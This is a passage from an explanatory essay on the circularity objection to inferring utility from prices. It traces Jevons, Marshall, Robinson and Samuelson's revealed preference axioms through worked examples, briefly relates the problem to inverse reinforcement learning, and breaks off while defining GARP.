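# Utility measured by price: the circularity objection, and what it means for inferring human wants from choices

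## Utility, price and the step from choice to want

Economic theories of choice say that people choose the available option with the most utility. Some economists have meant a feeling of pleasure by utility, and others only an option's place in a person's ranking. Nobody can observe utility in either sense, so economists infer it, mostly from what people buy and at what price. They have also used it to explain those same purchases and prices. The circularity objection is that utility cannot explain prices or choices if they are the only evidence of it. The dispute goes back to the economics of the 1870s and has a present-day counterpart in machine learning, where programs infer people's wants from their behavior and then act on the result.

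### Jevons's theory of value

William Stanley Jevons (1835–1882) was an English economist and logician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Stanley Jevons* counts him among the main contributors to the "marginal revolution", the shift from classical to neoclassical economics. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), he set out to answer the old question of why goods exchange for one another at the rates they do, for example why a ton of pig iron might trade for an ounce of gold and not for more or less.

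The prevailing view was that the value of goods comes from the labour needed to make them. Jevons thought the facts refuted this. Rare old books and coins fetch high prices although no amount of labour can now produce more of them. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, would be worth no more than its usable materials if nobody found a use for it, however much labour had gone into building it. His own view, which he called somewhat novel, was that "value depends entirely upon utility". Labour affects value only indirectly, by changing the supply of a good. The supply affects how useful a little more of the good would be, and that usefulness determines its value.

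Water is an obvious difficulty for measuring utility by price. Adam Smith had pointed out that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys scarcely anything, while a diamond has hardly any use and buys a great deal. To resolve this, Jevons separated the utility of the whole supply from the utility of a bit more. He asks the reader to divide a day's food into ten equal parts. A person who loses the last tenth will suffer little. They will feel the loss of a second tenth distinctly, the loss of a third tenth will do them real harm, and if the cuts go on they will starve. So the food as a whole has a utility that Jevons was willing to call infinite, while the last tenth has very little. Similarly, people would die without any water, but they usually have so much that another quart makes no difference to them, and the price reflects the utility of that extra quart. In a drought, the price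 would reflect a much more urgent need.

Jevons called the utility of a small further amount of a good its "final degree of utility". Economists now call it marginal utility. If *u* is the total utility of a quantity *x*, marginal utility is *du/dx*, the rate at which *u* grows as *x* grows. Jevons's general law is that marginal utility sooner or later falls as the quantity rises. It need not fall to zero, and he thought that the desire for articles of taste or curiosity, once aroused, had hardly any limit.

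### The condition at which buying stops

Jevons connected utility to prices by imagining two parties, one holding only corn and the other only beef, who can trade ten pounds of corn for one of beef. The corn-holder wants to keep trading as long as ten pounds of corn are less useful to them than a pound of beef, and the beef-holder wants to keep trading as long as ten pounds of corn are more useful to them. Each trade leaves the corn-holder with less corn and the beef-holder with less beef, so the gains shrink. Trade stops when another small exchange at the same rate would benefit neither party. At that point, a pound of beef has ten times the marginal utility of a pound of corn for both of them.

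The algebra is short. Suppose the first party, A, starts with a quantity *a* of corn and the second, B, with a quantity *b* of beef, and *x* of corn changes hands for *y* of beef. Write *c* for the marginal utility of corn and *m* for that of beef, each depending on how much the party holds. Then

*c*<sub>A</sub>(*a* − *x*) / *m*<sub>A</sub>(*y*) = *y* / *x* = *c*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) / *m*<sub>B</sub>(*b* − *y*).

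That makes two equations, one for each party, with two unknowns, *x* and *y*. Anyone who knew the stocks and the utility functions could work out how much would change hands and at what rate. In this direction, the theory explains prices by deriving the rate of exchange from wants and supplies.

With money in the picture, the same reasoning covers a shopper who faces fixed prices. The modern statement is that marginal utility divided by price is the same for every good the person buys:

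*MU*<sub>1</sub> / *p*<sub>1</sub> = *MU*<sub>2</sub> / *p*<sub>2</sub> = … = λ.

If one good gave more utility per pound spent than another, the shopper could do better by moving a pound from the second to the first. If the shopper buys none of a good, its first unit would give no more than λ per pound. In this made-up example, a shopper has £14 to spend on bread at £2 a loaf and cheese at £4 a piece, and each further unit adds utility as follows.

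| Unit | Loaf adds | Per £1 | Cheese adds | Per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 36 | 9 |
| Second | 16 | 8 | 24 | 6 |
| Third | 12 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Fifth | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The best plan is to spend each pound where it adds the most utility, which buys three loaves and two pieces of cheese. The last loaf adds 12 for £2 and the last piece of cheese adds 24 for £4, so each adds 6 per pound. The basket's total utility is 108. Swapping a piece of cheese for two more loaves, or two loaves for a third piece of cheese, would lower the total to 96.

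The common figure, λ, is the marginal utility of money, or the utility of one more unit of spending. Because bread and cheese come in whole units here, the last pound spent brought a utility of 6 and the next would bring only 4. If the goods were as finely divisible as Jevons assumed, the two figures would be equal. λ differs from person to person. Jevons compared a family living on fifty pounds a year with one living on a thousand. A penny buys the same amount of bread for both, but the richer family's wants are so much closer to being satisfied that an extra pennyworth is much less useful to them.

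An observer who sees the prices and the basket, but not the utilities, has to work backwards. If the shopper is choosing well, the observer can conclude that the last piece of cheese was worth roughly twice as much to the shopper as the last loaf, because it cost twice as much. The observer cannot tell whether the loaf and the cheese had utilities of 12 and 24 or 120 and 240, because multiplying every utility in the table by ten also multiplies the marginal utility of money by ten, and the shopper leaves with the same basket. A price equals marginal utility divided by the marginal utility of money, and the observer doesn't know the marginal utility of money.

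What the utility figures mean depends on whether utility is cardinal or ordinal. If it is cardinal, the sizes of the differences are meaningful, so the second loaf does add four units less than the first for this shopper. Only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If utility is ordinal, the numbers show only the order of preference, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Squaring every total, for example, would leave the shopper's ranking of baskets unchanged. For small changes, squaring multiplies all the marginal utilities at a given basket by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same and the equilibrium condition still holds. But the law of falling marginal utility may no longer hold. If utility grows as the square root of the quantity, each unit adds less than the one before, but after squaring, each unit adds the same amount.

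Histories of economics usually class Jevons as a cardinalist. Moscati (2013), in *Were Jevons, Menger, and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, argues that the division into cardinal and ordinal utility is inadequate, and that an older idea of measurement existed, in which measuring a thing means finding its ratio to a unit. On this reading, Jevons and fellow marginalists Carl Menger and Léon Walras were asking whether anyone could find a unit of utility, which is more demanding than ranking differences in utility. Bocconi University's summary of the article dates the turn to ordinal utility from Vilfredo Pareto, around 1900, to John Hicks's *Value and Capital* in 1939. Jevons's own remarks fit Moscati's account fairly well. He found a unit of pleasure hard even to conceive, and doubted that one could often call one pleasure an exact multiple of another.

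### Measuring feelings by their effects

That left Jevons with a mathematical theory of quantities that he did not expect anyone to measure directly. He answered that physicists cannot observe gravity itself either, so they measure it by its effects on the motion of a pendulum. Feelings also have effects, since they prompt people to buy and sell, to work and to rest. "The will is our pendulum", he wrote, and the price lists of the markets record its swings. He was confident that every clerk and book-keeper in the country was already writing down the numbers economists needed, in ledgers, share lists and Custom-house returns, but economics lacked a complete and orderly collection of them. He looked at some old figures for corn, and hoped that good enough statistics of quantities and prices would let him work out how the marginal utility of each important good varies, because he held that price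 is "the only test we have" of a good's utility to its buyer.

Jevons claimed less for the method than the image of the pendulum suggests. Choices let an economist judge whether two feelings are equal or unequal, and the theory needs this judgement only at the point where a buyer stops. In Jevons's example, salt is a penny a pound. A household buys salt until one more pound would be worth no more to it than the penny, and nobody has to estimate what salt as a whole does for them. Jevons also refused to compare one mind with another. One person might feel everything a thousand times more strongly than their neighbour, and if the difference ran evenly through all their feelings, their conduct would not reveal it. He also didn't expect individual buyers to adjust smoothly to prices. When sugar gets dearer, many people change nothing, and a few stop buying it altogether. Only the average consumption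 of a large population would change gradually with the price.

Jevons argued that a mind can weigh its own pleasures without any unit, and quoted the Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain in support. Bain held that it is an "identical proposition", true by its terms alone, to say that the greater of two pleasures, or the one that appears greater, sways the action, because "it is this resulting action that alone determines which is the greater". Jevons concluded that nobody can make a choice without indicating an excess of pleasure in some direction. This claim is much stronger than the pendulum comparison requires. A pendulum's swing is evidence about gravity, and evidence can mislead. But if the action alone determines which pleasure was greater, no action could ever show that a person had chosen the lesser one.

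Alfred Marshall made the same step from price to desire, with more qualifications. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), he held that desires can't be measured directly, only through their outward effects. In the cases that mostly concern economists, the measure is the price a person will pay to satisfy the desire. His example is a man who buys ten pounds of tea a year at two shillings (24 pence) a pound. The man would have paid ten shillings for a single pound rather than go without, and might use thirty pounds if tea were free. Since he buys the tenth pound and not the eleventh, two shillings measures the marginal utility of tea to him. Marshall calls a full list of how much the man would buy at each price (six pounds at 50 pence, ten at 24, thirteen at 17) his demand schedule. The list holds only while the man's tastes stay the same. Someone who hears a lot of good music may well come to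 want more of it, but Marshall treats this as a change in the person.

Money serves only as a means of comparison here, and the evidence is the person's hesitation. If a man cannot decide whether to spend a few pence on a cigar, a cup of tea or a ride home, Marshall would say that he expects equal pleasure from each. If the man then thinks of a poor invalid he could help with the same pence, and hesitates again, the economist treats that motive as equally strong, without judging which motive is better. The measure is less reliable between people. A clerk on £100 a year will walk to work through heavier rain than a clerk on £300, because the same fare represents a larger benefit to the poorer man. Marshall thought that such differences largely cancel out between large groups with similar incomes, such as a thousand people in Leeds and a thousand in Sheffield.

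In a footnote, Marshall concedes that if direct measurement were possible, we would keep two accounts, one of people's desires and one of the satisfaction they get from fulfilling them, and the two might differ considerably. Some desires are impulsive, some come from habit, some do the person only harm, and many rest on expectations that are never met. Since neither account is available, he uses the strength of the motive, "with all its faults", as the measure of both. Using one measure for both hardly affects predictions of what people will buy, but it matters a great deal to anyone who uses choices as a guide to what would be good for people.

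Later economists tried to study choices without referring to feelings. Revealed preference, an approach that goes back to Paul Samuelson, treats a choice of one affordable option over another as showing a preference for it. The shopper with £14 could have spent it on five loaves and one piece of cheese, but bought three loaves and two pieces of cheese instead. Under this approach, the choice shows that they prefer the basket they bought, and the observer doesn't need to measure the pleasure either basket gives.

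Computer scientists infer wants from choices in a field called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how much the agent (a person, an animal or a machine) wants it. A policy is a rule for what the agent does, or how likely it is to take each action, in each situation. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. For the bread-and-cheese shopper, the reward function is the table of utilities, the policy is what they buy at each set of prices, and the planner is their habit of spending each pound where it adds the most utility. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy that does well by a given reward function, whereas IRL takes an agent's behaviour in a known environment and finds a reward function that would account for it. To do that, the programmer has to assume something about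 the planner, much as Jevons assumed that his buyers stop when a little more is no longer worth its price.

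## The objection: utility read off prices cannot explain them

If the price of a good is the only evidence of its marginal utility, an economist who explains the price by the marginal utility seems to be using the price to explain itself. Jevons's critics made versions of this objection within a few years of his book, and economists were still making it in the 1960s. The versions differ in what they mean and in how seriously they weaken the explanation.

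### Cairnes, Hyndman and Robinson

John Elliott Cairnes (1823–1875), who wrote *Some Leading Principles of Political Economy* (1874), belonged to the classical school that Jevons was attacking. John Stuart Mill, the school's most eminent member, wrote to him about Jevons's new book in December 1871. Mill had not seen it but expected to dislike it, partly because its notation implied "greater precision in the data than the questions admit of". Maas quotes the letter in *William Stanley Jevons and the Making of Modern Economics* and describes Cairnes's own review as sceptical. Cairnes's objections went further than Mill's and included the charge that the utility theory of value is circular, according to the abstract of *Some reactions to Jevons' mathematical program* (1985), an article on how the two men received the book. Better statistics might have satisfied Mill, but it is less obvious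 how more price data would answer the charge that Jevons was using prices to explain prices.

Henry Hyndman, an English socialist and follower of Karl Marx, objected that marginal utility theory restates what economists already knew and gives them nothing to check, but he did not call it circular. His lecture *The Final Futility of Final Utility* (1896), written as a direct challenge to Jevons's followers, called marginal utility the old doctrine of supply and demand "with a veil over its face". He quoted an earlier writer, Lord Lauderdale, who had attributed the low value of water to its abundance and noted that it acquires value at once if it becomes scarce in a siege or on a sea voyage. Lauderdale needed only the quantity of water and the demand for it to make this point, so Hyndman could not see what Jevons had added. He also complained that Jevons offered no working hypothesis and so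 had "nothing to verify".

Hyndman's best example comes from David Ricardo, the classical economist. Suppose a person gives 2,000 times as much cloth for a pound of gold as for a pound of iron. Ricardo thought this proved only that gold costs 2,000 times as much to produce, not that it is 2,000 times as useful to that person. Jevons had a partial answer, because his theory concerns the usefulness of one more pound of each metal, and people with plenty of iron and very little gold might well have an urgent use for one more pound of gold. But he still needs evidence that the additional pound of gold has 2,000 times the utility of the additional pound of iron. If his evidence is that people pay 2,000 times as much for it, he has made the claim more precise without giving any new reason to believe it.

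Hyndman also noticed that Jevons derives the old law that goods producers can make in any quantity exchange, in the long run, in proportion to their cost of production. An economist can look up costs without knowing anything about people's wants, so for such goods costs alone appear to be enough to predict prices. The point is fair for typewriters, Hyndman's own example, but it helps little with corn after a bad harvest, when nobody can produce more until next year. In a note to the lecture, Hyndman conceded that the prices of old china, rare stamps and ancient statues depend on what buyers want and can afford. To explain those prices he needed something like utility, which he couldn't measure either.

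The best-known statement of the circularity objection is by Joan Robinson, a Cambridge economist. In *Economic Philosophy* (1962), she called utility a metaphysical concept of "impregnable circularity". Utility is the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, and the fact that people want to buy them shows that they have utility. She later made much the same point in a textbook passage, quoted in the MacroBusiness blog post *Robinson* (2014), where utility is what makes individuals want to buy commodities, and they buy commodities "to enjoy utility consuming them".

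Robinson defined metaphysical language, in a passage that MacroBusiness quotes, as language that conveys no facts, describes no logical relations and gives no precise instructions, "and yet is calculated to affect conduct". She suspected that neoclassical economics had an underlying moral purpose, to make profits look as respectable as wages. Someone could accept her charge of circularity and reject this diagnosis, since a political use doesn't make a circular argument any better or worse. But the diagnosis explains why the circularity bothered her. If she is right, people who hear that a market gives them the most utility have learned only that people buy what they buy, yet they may take it as a reason to approve of the market.

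Each half of Robinson's circle would be harmless on its own. Economists may define utility as whatever makes people buy, and they may also treat purchases as evidence of a cause, as Jevons treated the swing of a pendulum as evidence of gravity. The problem arises if economists never learn anything about the cause except that people buy. Jevons tried to learn more, and his calculation about corn shows how far he got.

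### Jevons's calculation from corn prices

Jevons wanted numerical laws of utility. His method starts from the condition at which buying stops, which for a single good is

marginal utility of the good = price × marginal utility of money.

If an economist knows how much people buy at various prices, and the marginal utility of money stays constant, then each price gives the marginal utility of the good at the corresponding quantity, apart from the choice of unit. Jevons proposed this as a first approximation. The best figures he found for corn came from an estimate nearly two centuries old.

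The estimate comes from Charles Davenant, an English writer of the late seventeenth century. Economists usually credited it to his friend Gregory King, a pioneer of statistics, but Jevons could not find it in King's treatise. It gives the price of corn after harvests of different sizes, and Jevons restated it with the average harvest and the average price both set at 1. He then fitted this formula, in which *x* is the size of the harvest:

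price = 0.824 / (*x* − 0.12)².

| Harvest | Davenant's price | Price Jevons calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.36 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.78 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.45 |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.58 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.71 |

Jevons's formula divides 0.824 by the square of *x* − 0.12, where *x* is the harvest as a fraction of a full one. It gives a price of 1.06 for a full harvest (0.824 / 0.88²), 5.71 for half a harvest (0.824 / 0.38²), and 1.354 for nine-tenths of a harvest (0.824 / 0.78²). Jevons printed the last figure as 1.36 instead of 1.35, an error too small to matter. The price varies roughly inversely with the square of the supply. An exact inverse-square rule would multiply the price by four when the harvest is halved, but Jevons's formula multiplies it by about 5.4 because he subtracts 0.12 from the harvest before squaring.

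Jevons had reasons for the shape of the curve that did not come from the table. He thought the price should never fall to zero, because people with more corn than they could eat would feed it to horses, poultry and cattle, and he had heard that Americans sometimes burned it as fuel. He also thought the price should become infinite before the corn ran out, because famine would then be close. In his formula this happens at 12 per cent of a normal harvest. These reasons are about how people use corn, and someone could give them without seeing any prices. But they restrict the curve only loosely. Many falling curves never reach zero and rise steeply near famine, and Jevons took the constants in his formula, 0.824 and 0.12, from Davenant's prices.

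Jevons also had some outside evidence. Thomas Tooke, a historian of prices, estimated that English farmers gained seven million pounds a year in 1795 and 1796 from a wheat crop that was one-eighth short. If the price had risen only in proportion to the shortage, the farmers would have received the same total as usual and gained nothing. Jevons's formula gives a price of about 1.45 for seven-eighths of a harvest, so farmers would receive about 19 per cent more than in a normal year. Tooke's estimate could have contradicted the formula, but it agrees on the direction of the change. Jevons still would not vouch for Davenant's figures, which another commentator, Thornton, had called probably exceedingly inaccurate.

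However, Tooke's evidence is about how the price of corn varies with the quantity, and Jevons's formula is for price. He presented it that way, although he placed it just after his method for finding the laws of utility. To turn it into a formula for marginal utility, he would have to multiply it by the marginal utility of money. If the marginal utility of money is constant, he can set it to 1, and the marginal utilities are then the same numbers as the prices. An economist who then explained the price of corn after a bad harvest by its high marginal utility would be explaining the price with the same number.

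### The marginal utility of money

The assumption that makes the two columns match is least believable for corn, as Jevons admitted. When bread becomes much more expensive, poor families must spend more of their income on it and cut back on other things. Each remaining pound would then meet a more urgent need, so the marginal utility of money rises. Jevons concluded that his method "will hardly apply" to the main items of people's spending, and counted corn among the harder cases.

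Suppose the marginal utility of money, λ, is 1 in a normal year, and compare a world where it stays at 1 as corn becomes scarce with one where it rises.

| Harvest | Davenant's price | Marginal utility of corn if λ stays at 1 | λ in the other world | Marginal utility of corn in the other world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 11.0 |

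Corn prices are the same in both worlds, but when the harvest is halved, a little more corn becomes five and a half times as useful in one world as in a normal year, and eleven times as useful in the other. λ could even fall to about 0.18 after half a harvest without contradicting the prices, and then corn would be no more useful in a famine than in a normal year. Nobody would believe this, but only because of what everyone knows about hunger.

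Jevons's method has a problem whether or not the marginal utility of money is constant. If it is constant, the curve of marginal utility repeats the curve of prices, and if it varies, the prices do not determine the curve of marginal utility at all. In a passage about foreign trade, Jevons wrote that anyone who pays a high price must have either a very great need of the thing they buy or very little need of what they give for it. He was arguing that the buyer gains in both cases, which is true if the buyer chooses well. But someone trying to measure the need from the price cannot tell the two cases apart.

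Jevons expected better statistics to solve the problem eventually. As a first step, he wanted to know what proportion of their spending poor people devote to food at different food prices. Suppose a family buys less meat when the price of bread rises. An economist who already knows the marginal utility of meat at each quantity can divide it by the price of meat to get the marginal utility of money. But to find the marginal utility of meat from prices, the economist must first know the marginal utility of money. Further assumptions can help, for instance that the usefulness of meat does not depend on how much bread the family eats. Jevons knew how shaky that assumption would be, since he thought the ways one good replaces another were among the greatest difficulties for the whole project.

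The method works best for goods that hardly affect a family's budget. Thomas Chalmers, a Scottish clergyman who wrote on economics, had claimed that British families each spent less than sixpence a year on nutmeg and would buy almost as much if the price doubled or trebled. Jevons agreed that the marginal utility of money would barely change, so nutmeg's marginal utility would be directly proportional to its price. If the price rose a lot, he reasoned, people would either almost give nutmeg up or need it so much that even a small reduction would annoy them. Each outcome implies a differently shaped utility curve. Jevons concluded that nutmeg had a high utility because Chalmers had said people would keep buying it, and he would have drawn the other curve if they had stopped.

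By contrast, when the price of sugar rose quickly in 1855, some grocers did not sell a single pound until it came down again. Jevons argued that people who kept buying sugar would have had to cut back on more necessary things, whose marginal utility rises faster than that of sugar. This is plausible, and it uses a fact from outside the sugar market, namely that sugar took up a noticeable share of a family's spending while nutmeg did not. An economist could use it to make predictions about other goods by first looking at their shares of spending. But for sugar itself, the main evidence that people found other things more necessary was that they gave up sugar.

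### From prices to utilities and back

Jevons argues in a circle when he infers the utilities of mutton and beef from their prices, then derives the prices from those utilities. He reports that the wholesale price of mutton exceeded that of beef in the ratio of 9 to 8 on average. He concludes that people value mutton more than beef in the same proportion, since otherwise they would not buy the dearer meat, and that the marginal utilities are therefore also in the ratio of 9 to 8. He then says it is certain that the prices will keep this ratio as long as the utilities do.

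He does make one claim in the passage that goes beyond the ratio. Because most people have almost no preference between beef and mutton, he expects them to respond to a small shortage of beef by eating more mutton, without paying more for beef relative to mutton. The claim would be false if such a shortage raised the relative price of beef. But it depends on how easily one meat replaces the other, not on the number 9/8.

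The general argument takes only a few lines. For each good that a person buys, the equilibrium condition is *MU* = λ*p*. If the person buys ten goods, an observer has ten prices and ten such equations, but eleven unknowns, namely the ten marginal utilities and λ. Whatever positive number the observer picks for λ, the equations give a set of marginal utilities that fits. Dividing one equation by another removes λ and leaves

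*MU*<sub>1</sub> / *MU*<sub>2</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub> / *p*<sub>2</sub>.

So prices give only the ratios of marginal utilities. If the observer infers a marginal utility ratio of 9/8 from the price ratio, and then uses it to "predict" the price ratio, the prediction cannot fail, because the 9/8 came from those prices.

The same equations can legitimately be used in the other direction, to derive prices from utility, as when Jevons derived the rate of exchange between corn and beef from wants and stocks. But that calculation needs utility functions obtained independently of the rate of exchange. Critics can accept that the theory would explain prices if someone had such functions, while denying that anyone does.

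Gold and silver show how a circular definition of utility can fit an unexpected price change without explaining it. From about 1700 until the 1870s, an ounce of gold rarely exchanged for much more or less than 15 ounces of silver. French law fixed the ratio at 15½ for its currency, and Jevons wrote this as an equation in which the utility of gold is 15½ times that of silver. Silver then fell sharply, and in July 1876 an ounce of gold was worth 22½ ounces of silver in London. If the price ratio is the only evidence of the utility ratio, we can replace 15½ with 22½ in the equation, but this doesn't explain why silver fell. Jevons attributed the fall mainly to France suspending its law and to Germany and the Scandinavian countries giving up silver money, and partly to large new supplies from Nevada. These are good explanations, and historians could check each one without measuring anyone's utility.

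### One purchase fits any theory of it

An observer who sees one purchase, including the whole basket and its prices, can always write down a utility function that makes that basket the best one the shopper could afford. The observer doesn't need to know anything else about the shopper to do this.

Take the shopper from the earlier example, who spent £14 on three loaves at £2 and two pieces of cheese at £4. Let the utility of a basket be whatever the basket costs in the shop:

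utility = 2 × loaves + 4 × pieces of cheese.

The basket the shopper bought has a utility of 14. Any other basket the shopper could afford costs £14 or less, and so has a utility of 14 or less. No affordable basket has a higher utility than the chosen one, so this function rationalises the purchase. The same argument works for any number of goods and any prices, as long as the shopper spends the whole budget. If the shopper had kept £4, the observer could still rationalise the purchase by counting unspent pounds as another good, with a utility of 1 each.

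Values taken from the price tags would equally rationalise buying seven loaves and no cheese, or one loaf and three pieces of cheese, because those baskets also cost £14. A shopper who chose among the £14 baskets by rolling a die would still count as maximising utility. This utility function only makes the chosen basket tie for first place, but other functions make it the sole winner. Suppose the shopper wants bread and cheese only in the proportion of three loaves to two pieces, and more of either on its own is useless. Then three loaves and two pieces of cheese give the shopper more utility than anything else £14 will buy.

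These two functions describe very different shoppers. One would swap two loaves for a piece of cheese until the bread ran out, while the other would never make that swap. The table of utilities in the earlier example describes a third shopper, who likes both foods but gets less from each further unit. All three could leave the shop with the same basket, and someone who sees only that basket cannot tell which shopper filled it. An inverse reinforcement learning program that observes a person in only one environment has the same difficulty identifying the person's reward function.

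A second purchase can distinguish between some of these utility functions. Suppose cheese falls to £2 and the shopper again has £14. Under the function that copied the old prices, cheese gives twice as much utility as bread for the same money, so the shopper should buy seven pieces of cheese and no bread. A shopper who wants a fixed proportion should buy four loaves and three pieces of cheese. The single-purchase argument therefore holds only for one set of prices. An observer can always make up a new utility function for the new prices, but if an economist requires the same function to cover both purchases, the second purchase could prove the economist wrong. Samuelson, who admitted that many versions of utility theory were circular, built his tests on purchases at several sets of prices.

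### Three charges in one objection

Calling Jevons's theory circular can mean at least three things: that it is true by definition, that it has no independent test, or that it names a cause without describing one. A theory could have any one of these faults without the others.

No evidence can disprove a claim that is true by definition. Bain's remark that the action alone determines which pleasure was greater makes the theory true by definition, and so does Robinson's summary of it. Jevons sometimes moved towards the same position. He had argued that gambling is a sure way to lose utility in the long run, because the pound a gambler loses matters more than the pound they might win. When a correspondent objected, Jevons replied that he had left out the pleasure of the game itself. If someone prefers to spend money at the gaming table, he wrote, the economist "can make no conclusive objection".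 His original claim was open to doubt, but the reply lets an economist credit gamblers with whatever amount of pleasure makes their losses worthwhile.

But Bain's reading of the theory is not the only one. If utility is a feeling of pleasure, people may well buy things that give them less pleasure than something else they could have had, and Marshall, who thought that many desires come from impulse or habit, expected them to. The law that marginal utility falls as the quantity rises could also be false. So the single-purchase argument shows only that, for every purchase that uses up the budget, some utility function makes that purchase a best one. This weak claim does not make the whole theory true by definition.

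The argument does establish that the theory has no independent test when the only evidence is a single purchase at a single set of prices. To that extent, Hyndman was right when he said that Jevons had nothing to verify. A purchase that could not have counted against the theory doesn't support it either, even if the theory is true. Purchases at other prices might provide a test, or perhaps signs of what people want that don't come from the market.

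The remaining charge is that "utility" is only a label for whatever makes people pay. In Molière's classic example of such a label, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He may be right that something in opium causes sleep, but he hasn't explained what it is. Some economists talked about utility in much the same way. Irving Fisher, in *Is "Utility" the Most Suitable Term for the Concept It Is Used to Denote?*, reports that Pareto wanted to keep "utility" for real usefulness to society and to use a new word, "ophelimity", for "the value-making quality" in the analysis of prices. This would have ended a confusion between what is good for people and what they will pay for. But it identifies the quality by its effect on value, so using that quality to explain value would be rather like the doctor's explanation of opium.

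Jevons was partly open to this charge as well. He expected the numerical laws of utility to be "mere aggregates of mathematical symbols intended to replace a tabular statement", and did not think anyone would be able to explain them exactly. But his account of how the need for food fades as people eat more does roughly describe a cause, and it is not derived from prices.

The single-purchase argument cannot show whether such a description is right, because a utility function can fit a purchase perfectly and still describe the shopper very badly. The function that copies its utilities from the price tags is an example. If an observer wrote a new one every time the prices changed, each would fit that day's shopping, but together they would describe a shopper who wanted cheese half as much, compared with bread, on the day the shop halved the price of cheese.

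## The reply that consistent choice can be tested across prices

Samuelson accepted much of the circularity objection before he answered it. His 1938 article *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* begins by listing the assumptions about utility that economists had given up since the nineteenth century. Samuelson thought that once they stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, it could no longer explain behaviour "in other than a circular sense". In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), he conceded that economists can very easily argue in a circle when they explain purchases by preferences and define those preferences by the purchases. He responded by working out which purchases the theory forbids, so that economists could look for them.

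Samuelson was just as critical of the newest theory of his day, in which John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen proposed in 1934 to drop marginal utility and start from the rate at which a person would give up one good for another. They assumed that the more bread a person has, the less cheese they will give up for one more loaf. As Moscati recounts in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* (2005), their only defence was that experience had not contradicted this assumption. Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe it, other than that it leads to plausible demand curves. If that is the only reason, economists are once again inferring the assumption from the market behaviour they want to explain.

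Samuelson's alternative came from the theory of index numbers, which economists use to compare the cost of living between years. Backhouse, a historian of economics, traces the idea to a Harvard seminar in 1936, where Gottfried Haberler asked Samuelson how he knew the shape of indifference curves, the lines that join baskets a person ranks equally. Samuelson retorted that if they had any other shape, Haberler's theory of index numbers was worthless. He later realised he could derive the valid part of utility theory from a few axioms about consistent demand. The idea relies on comparing baskets between years. If this year's spending would have more than covered last year's basket, the shopper chose something else when they could have bought the same basket again.

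By the time Samuelson wrote his doctoral thesis in 1940, he wanted economics to consist of what he called "operationally meaningful theorems". Backhouse explains that Samuelson meant statements about the world that evidence could in principle refute.

### What a consistent shopper cannot do

The rule in the 1938 article later became known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, a person who buys one basket when they could have afforded another never buys the second when they could afford the first.

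Here is a shopper who breaks the rule.

| Day | Price of a loaf | Price of a piece of cheese | Basket bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 1 loaf, 2 pieces of cheese | £5 | £4 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 2 loaves, 1 piece of cheese | £5 | £4 |

On Monday, the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and had £1 left for more bread or cheese. If more of each good is always better, and the shopper bought the best basket they could afford, then Monday's basket must have a higher utility than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday, the shopper could have bought Monday's basket and had £1 left, so Tuesday's basket must have the higher utility. An observer could easily find a utility function that fits either purchase alone, but no function that values more of each good can fit both.

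If the baskets are swapped, the shopper buys two loaves and one piece of cheese for £4 on Monday, and one loaf and two pieces of cheese for £4 on Tuesday. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost £5, more than the shopper spent, so neither purchase shows a preference between the two baskets. Many utility functions now fit the choices. One of the simplest is the number of loaves multiplied by the number of pieces of cheese. A shopper who maximises this product spends half the money on each good, so on Monday £2 buys two loaves and £2 buys one piece of cheese.

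The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss an inconsistency among three. Suppose a shopper has £2 a day and buys one item each day.

| Day | Loaf | Piece of cheese | Bag of apples | Item bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | £3 | Loaf |
| Tuesday | £3 | £2 | £1 | Piece of cheese |
| Wednesday | £1 | £3 | £2 | Bag of apples |

On Monday, the shopper chose bread when they could have had cheese but could not afford the apples. On Tuesday, they chose cheese when they could have had apples, and on Wednesday apples when they could have had bread. Any two of these choices satisfy the weak axiom, but all three together rank bread above cheese, cheese above apples and apples above bread. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom (1950) rules out such loops, however many purchases they involve.

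Houthakker's axiom also filled a gap in Samuelson's results. Moscati explains that Samuelson had used the weak axiom alone to derive almost every restriction that utility maximisation places on demand. The exception was a symmetry in how the price of one good affects purchases of another. If the price of bread rises slightly and a shopper receives just enough money to make up for it, the change in how much cheese they buy should equal the change in how much bread they buy after an equal, similarly compensated rise in the price of cheese. This symmetry follows from the strong axiom but not from the weak one. Stanley Wong's *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* quotes Samuelson's announcement in 1950 that Houthakker's proof had completed "the programme begun a dozen years ago".

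Samuelson began by trying to do without utility, but his final theory has the same observable consequences as ordinal utility theory. This helps answer the circularity objection. Because both theories rule out the same purchases, a shopper whose choices form a loop contradicts ordinal utility theory, so that theory is not true by definition.

However, the strong axiom forbids a little too much. Suppose two brands of bread each cost £1 a loaf, and a shopper who cannot tell them apart buys four loaves of one brand this week and four of the other next week. The shopper could have afforded either basket in both weeks, so these choices break both the weak and the strong axioms, although the shopper has done nothing odd. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which Hal Varian introduced in 1982, allows such ties.

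To define GARP, write *p*<sub>t</sub> for the prices on occasion *t*, *x*<sub>t</sub> for the basket the person bought, and *p*<sub>t</sub>·*x*<sub>s</sub> for what basket *x*<sub>s</sub> would have cost at those prices. The purchase shows a preference for *x*<sub>t</sub> over *x*<sub>s</sub> if

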